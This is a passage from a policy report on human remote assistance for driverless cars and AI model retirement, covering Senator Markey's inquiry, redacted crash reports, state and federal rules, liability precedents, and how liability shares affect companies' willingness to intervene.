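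AI companies make firm promises of notice mostly to developers, who pay for access and have to rewrite software when a model is removed. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would remove the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its API in February 2026. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 15 days. Users of a companion app built on another company's model are in a weaker position still, because the model's provider notifies the app's maker and has no direct relationship with the app's users.

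These promises also cover only retirement. The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 left its model available, so no notice period applied to them. And a company can't keep its promise if a government orders it to take a model offline the same day. A better promise would cover any planned change that noticeably alters how a model behaves. It would allow exceptions for emergencies, but the company would have to explain each one afterward.

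### The rate nobody will publish

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in and how often this changes what the car does. None gave a figure. Their letters offer these reasons:

| Company | Reason for giving no rate |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies have no standard way to count, and the number is confidential |
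| Motional | None |
| Nuro | Details could weaken security, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | The letter skips the question, then cites trade secrets for unanswered ones in general |
| Waymo | The raw number isn't "material" to the software's performance, and rivals could learn from it |
| Zoox | None |

May Mobility and Waymo are partly right that the raw number of requests can mislead. Suppose one company's cars send 100 requests per 1,000 miles, but the software resolves 95 of them before anyone answers, while another company's cars send ten and wait for an answer every time. The first company looks ten times as dependent on people, though it uses half as many human answers. But that is a reason to standardize the definition. Companies could report requests, answers used, and answers that changed the car's plan.

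The confidentiality argument is weaker. A rival could learn little about Waymo's engineering from a single national figure published six months late, and it is hard to see how the figure would help a hacker. Motional volunteered a figure of this kind. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows progress on one problem, but a share doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

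Publishing rates could also do some harm, because a company that wants a better number can program its cars to ask for help less often, even when they need it. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that a company that cuts human involvement too far, or in the wrong way, might not survive a high-profile crash. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the rate next to figures for crashes, traffic violations and blocked roads.

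Markey also asked for a description of every crash, near-miss or "disengagement event" to which remote assistance had contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Waymo declined on February 17, 2026, citing confidentiality. Five weeks earlier, its agent in Michigan had given the wrong answer about the school bus, and the NTSB published its account of that error on March 3, according to a note in the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo could argue that an illegal pass with no crash fell outside the question. If so, the question was too narrow, because outsiders can't discover on their own a wrong answer that hurts nobody.

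### Redacted crash reports

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but can ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they don't request this for the narrative, the part that describes what happened. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only company to redact every narrative in full, until it released all 17 in May 2026.

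In Electrek's reading, the software wasn't at fault in most of those crashes. So the redactions had hidden evidence in Tesla's favor as well as the two crashes under remote control. The public had to guess what happened, and people tend to suspect a company that blacks out its crash reports.

Even with the narratives released, the field for operator type still doesn't show the remote driver in those two crashes. Of the 22 reports Tesla had filed by July 2026, Electrek found only one that listed the operator as remote. NHTSA could replace the field with a question about whether anyone outside the vehicle advised it, approved its plan or drove it in the minute before the crash. That would also catch bad advice, which the current field isn't designed to record.

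A company can be fined if its crash report leaves out what happened after the impact. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA on the October 2023 crash in San Francisco didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company agreed to pay two penalties for its reporting, rather than for the dragging itself: a $1.5 million civil penalty, and then a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

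### Rules for remote staff

California regulates remote staff more closely than the federal government does. The state requires information on data feeds and delays, and it sets training requirements, which Zoox cites in its letter. Nuro says the DMV reviews each of its California remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. A state law, whose main provisions were due to start on July 1, 2026, lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also gives a company two minutes to direct its cars away from an emergency zone after officials send it a message.

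A newer California rule penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). It would probably not have covered the blockage on Nueces Street in Austin, which lasted under three minutes by Waymo's account, or the incident at Sixth and Guadalupe, where firefighters spent several minutes trying to wave cars through. The rule should encourage companies to answer their hotlines, but a penalty that started sooner and rose with each minute would fit the harm better.

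The Teamsters union is suing the California DMV over the part of the state's new regulations that allows companies to seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, though one company, Zoox, operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and attaches training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could use those conditions as a starting point for standards covering all other companies.

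Federal officials have concentrated on what driverless cars do. In July 2026 the Transportation Department urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The administration was also working on requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

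Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AV Safety Data Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2026 | Require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries |
| Markey's planned bill on remote staff, announced in March 2026 | Set standards for where staff work, their qualifications and the delay, and require reporting |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Clarify NHTSA's authority and improve crash data |

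The first would be useful because, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it would produce a count of stranded cars. The second, announced in a press release from his office, could require companies to disclose the figures they withheld from him. Markey doesn't want to abolish remote assistance. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) grants that remote staff "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

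Office of Congressman Bob Latta's *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the third. An earlier draft would have overridden state restrictions on driverless vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). If a final law did that without setting a federal standard for remote staff, those workers could be less regulated than they are now.

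### Who is liable

Suppose a remote agent tells a car that the road is clear, the car's software fails to detect a pedestrian, and the car hits her. In the United States, she could sue the agent for carelessness, and could also sue the agent's employer, the maker of the software and perhaps the car's owner. State law governs most of these claims. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work, so the agent would rarely pay personally.

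Outsourcing complicates the question of who is liable. Waymo wrote in its letter that it manages its agents in the Philippines through "vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision". A company is usually less likely to be liable for a contractor's workers than for its own, but the more closely it supervises them, the harder it is to avoid responsibility. The pedestrian's lawyers would probably cite "direct Waymo supervision" as evidence that Waymo is responsible.

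No court appears to have ruled on an injury that a remote agent's advice and a driverless car's software caused together. The nearest decided cases involve other kinds of automation:

| Accident | How people and automation were involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, Germany, 2002 | An air traffic controller told an airliner to descend while its automatic warning system told the pilots to climb. It hit another plane, and 71 people died | In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide |
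| Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver wasn't watching the road | The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber |
| Key Largo, Florida, 2019 | A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for his phone, and the car killed a woman and badly injured a man | In 2025 a jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% |

The Überlingen case most resembles remote oversight, although the collision-avoidance system was ordinary automated software. The controller was working alone at night, with his phone lines and part of his radar system down for maintenance, and he didn't know what the collision-avoidance system had told the pilots. The case against the company's staff centered on its practice of leaving one controller on duty. A court taking the same approach to the Austin school bus would consider the agent's answer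 of "No" along with staffing, training and what the agent's screen showed.

In Tempe, the legal consequences fell on the person nearest the controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Remote agents could easily end up in the same position, because logs record exactly who clicked what.

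The Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and it added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has contested the verdict. A jury could similarly divide responsibility between a remote worker's employer and a software maker, but these are often the same company. The split would then matter less to the injured person than whether she can prove that the company was at fault in either role.

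Some European rules spare her much of that. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for most injuries it causes, whoever was at fault. A 2021 law on driverless vehicles also requires the keeper's insurance to cover the "technical supervisor", a person who can approve maneuvers or deactivate the vehicle remotely. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable if an update it controls makes a product defective, or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

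US law is less settled for chatbots, because courts are still deciding whether a model's output counts as a product. People hurt by the withdrawal of a model have the weakest legal prospects. Terms of service usually let a company end access, and US courts restrict claims for purely emotional harm, so a user grieving for GPT-4o would probably have no claim. Someone who lost access to an AI system that a hospital relied on for treatment might have a stronger case.

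### Whether liability discourages needed interventions

A company that fears lawsuits over its interventions might leave a dangerous system alone. The decision formula from earlier shows when this would happen. Suppose the company pays a share a of the harm its interventions cause and a share b of the harm from faults it fails to correct. It saves money by intervening when

p > aC / (aC + brL − aD).

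If a and b are equal, they cancel out, and the company's threshold is the one that is best for everybody. So liability distorts the decision only if it is heavier for acting than for failing to act, or the reverse. For example, let a justified intervention prevent nine times as much harm as a needless one causes, with no side damage:

| Share of harm from interventions the company pays | Share of harm from neglected faults it pays | Chance of a fault at which it intervenes |
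|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second row is the most worrying, and it could easily occur because a remote command that injures someone is logged with a time and a name, while harm from an uncorrected fault may be hard to trace to any decision. The third row resembles the 911 calls for sleeping riders. In the last row, the company sets the right threshold but has little reason to pay for better telemetry, because other people bear 90% of the harm.

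Giving companies immunity for interventions made in good faith would lower a without changing b. That would help in the second row, but it would encourage needless shutdowns if b is already high. It would also give companies less reason to check whether anyone is under the car before moving it. Holding companies responsible for faults they knew about but didn't fix seems better, and the EU directive partly does this by covering missing safety updates.

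US law already removes one deterrent to fixing a system after it injures someone. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the injured person can't use a later safety fix to prove negligence or a product defect. Tesla could therefore correct its remote driving software after the fence crash, and the safety monitor's lawyers couldn't use the correction to prove either. The rule doesn't protect a company whose fix injures someone else.

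The AI Act may discourage thorough repairs during its transition. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A company might therefore choose a small patch over the thorough repair an old system needs, because the repair would trigger all the new duties. An exemption for changes made only to correct a safety fault would remove that incentive.

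Discipline at work may influence a remote agent more than any lawsuit, since the agent will probably never be sued. Waymo says it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes" until the agent has completed remedial training. This prevents an agent who has misunderstood a rule from handling more cars before being retrained. But it also gives agents a reason to choose the answer least likely to be marked wrong, such as telling a car to wait when it is blocking an ambulance, and to keep quiet about errors nobody has noticed. Aurora says in its letter that it investigates why an error occurred, may change its tools as a result, and forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. An agent who realizes a minute later that the bus's lights were flashing is more likely to report it under Aurora's policy, while there may still be time to stop the car at the next bus.
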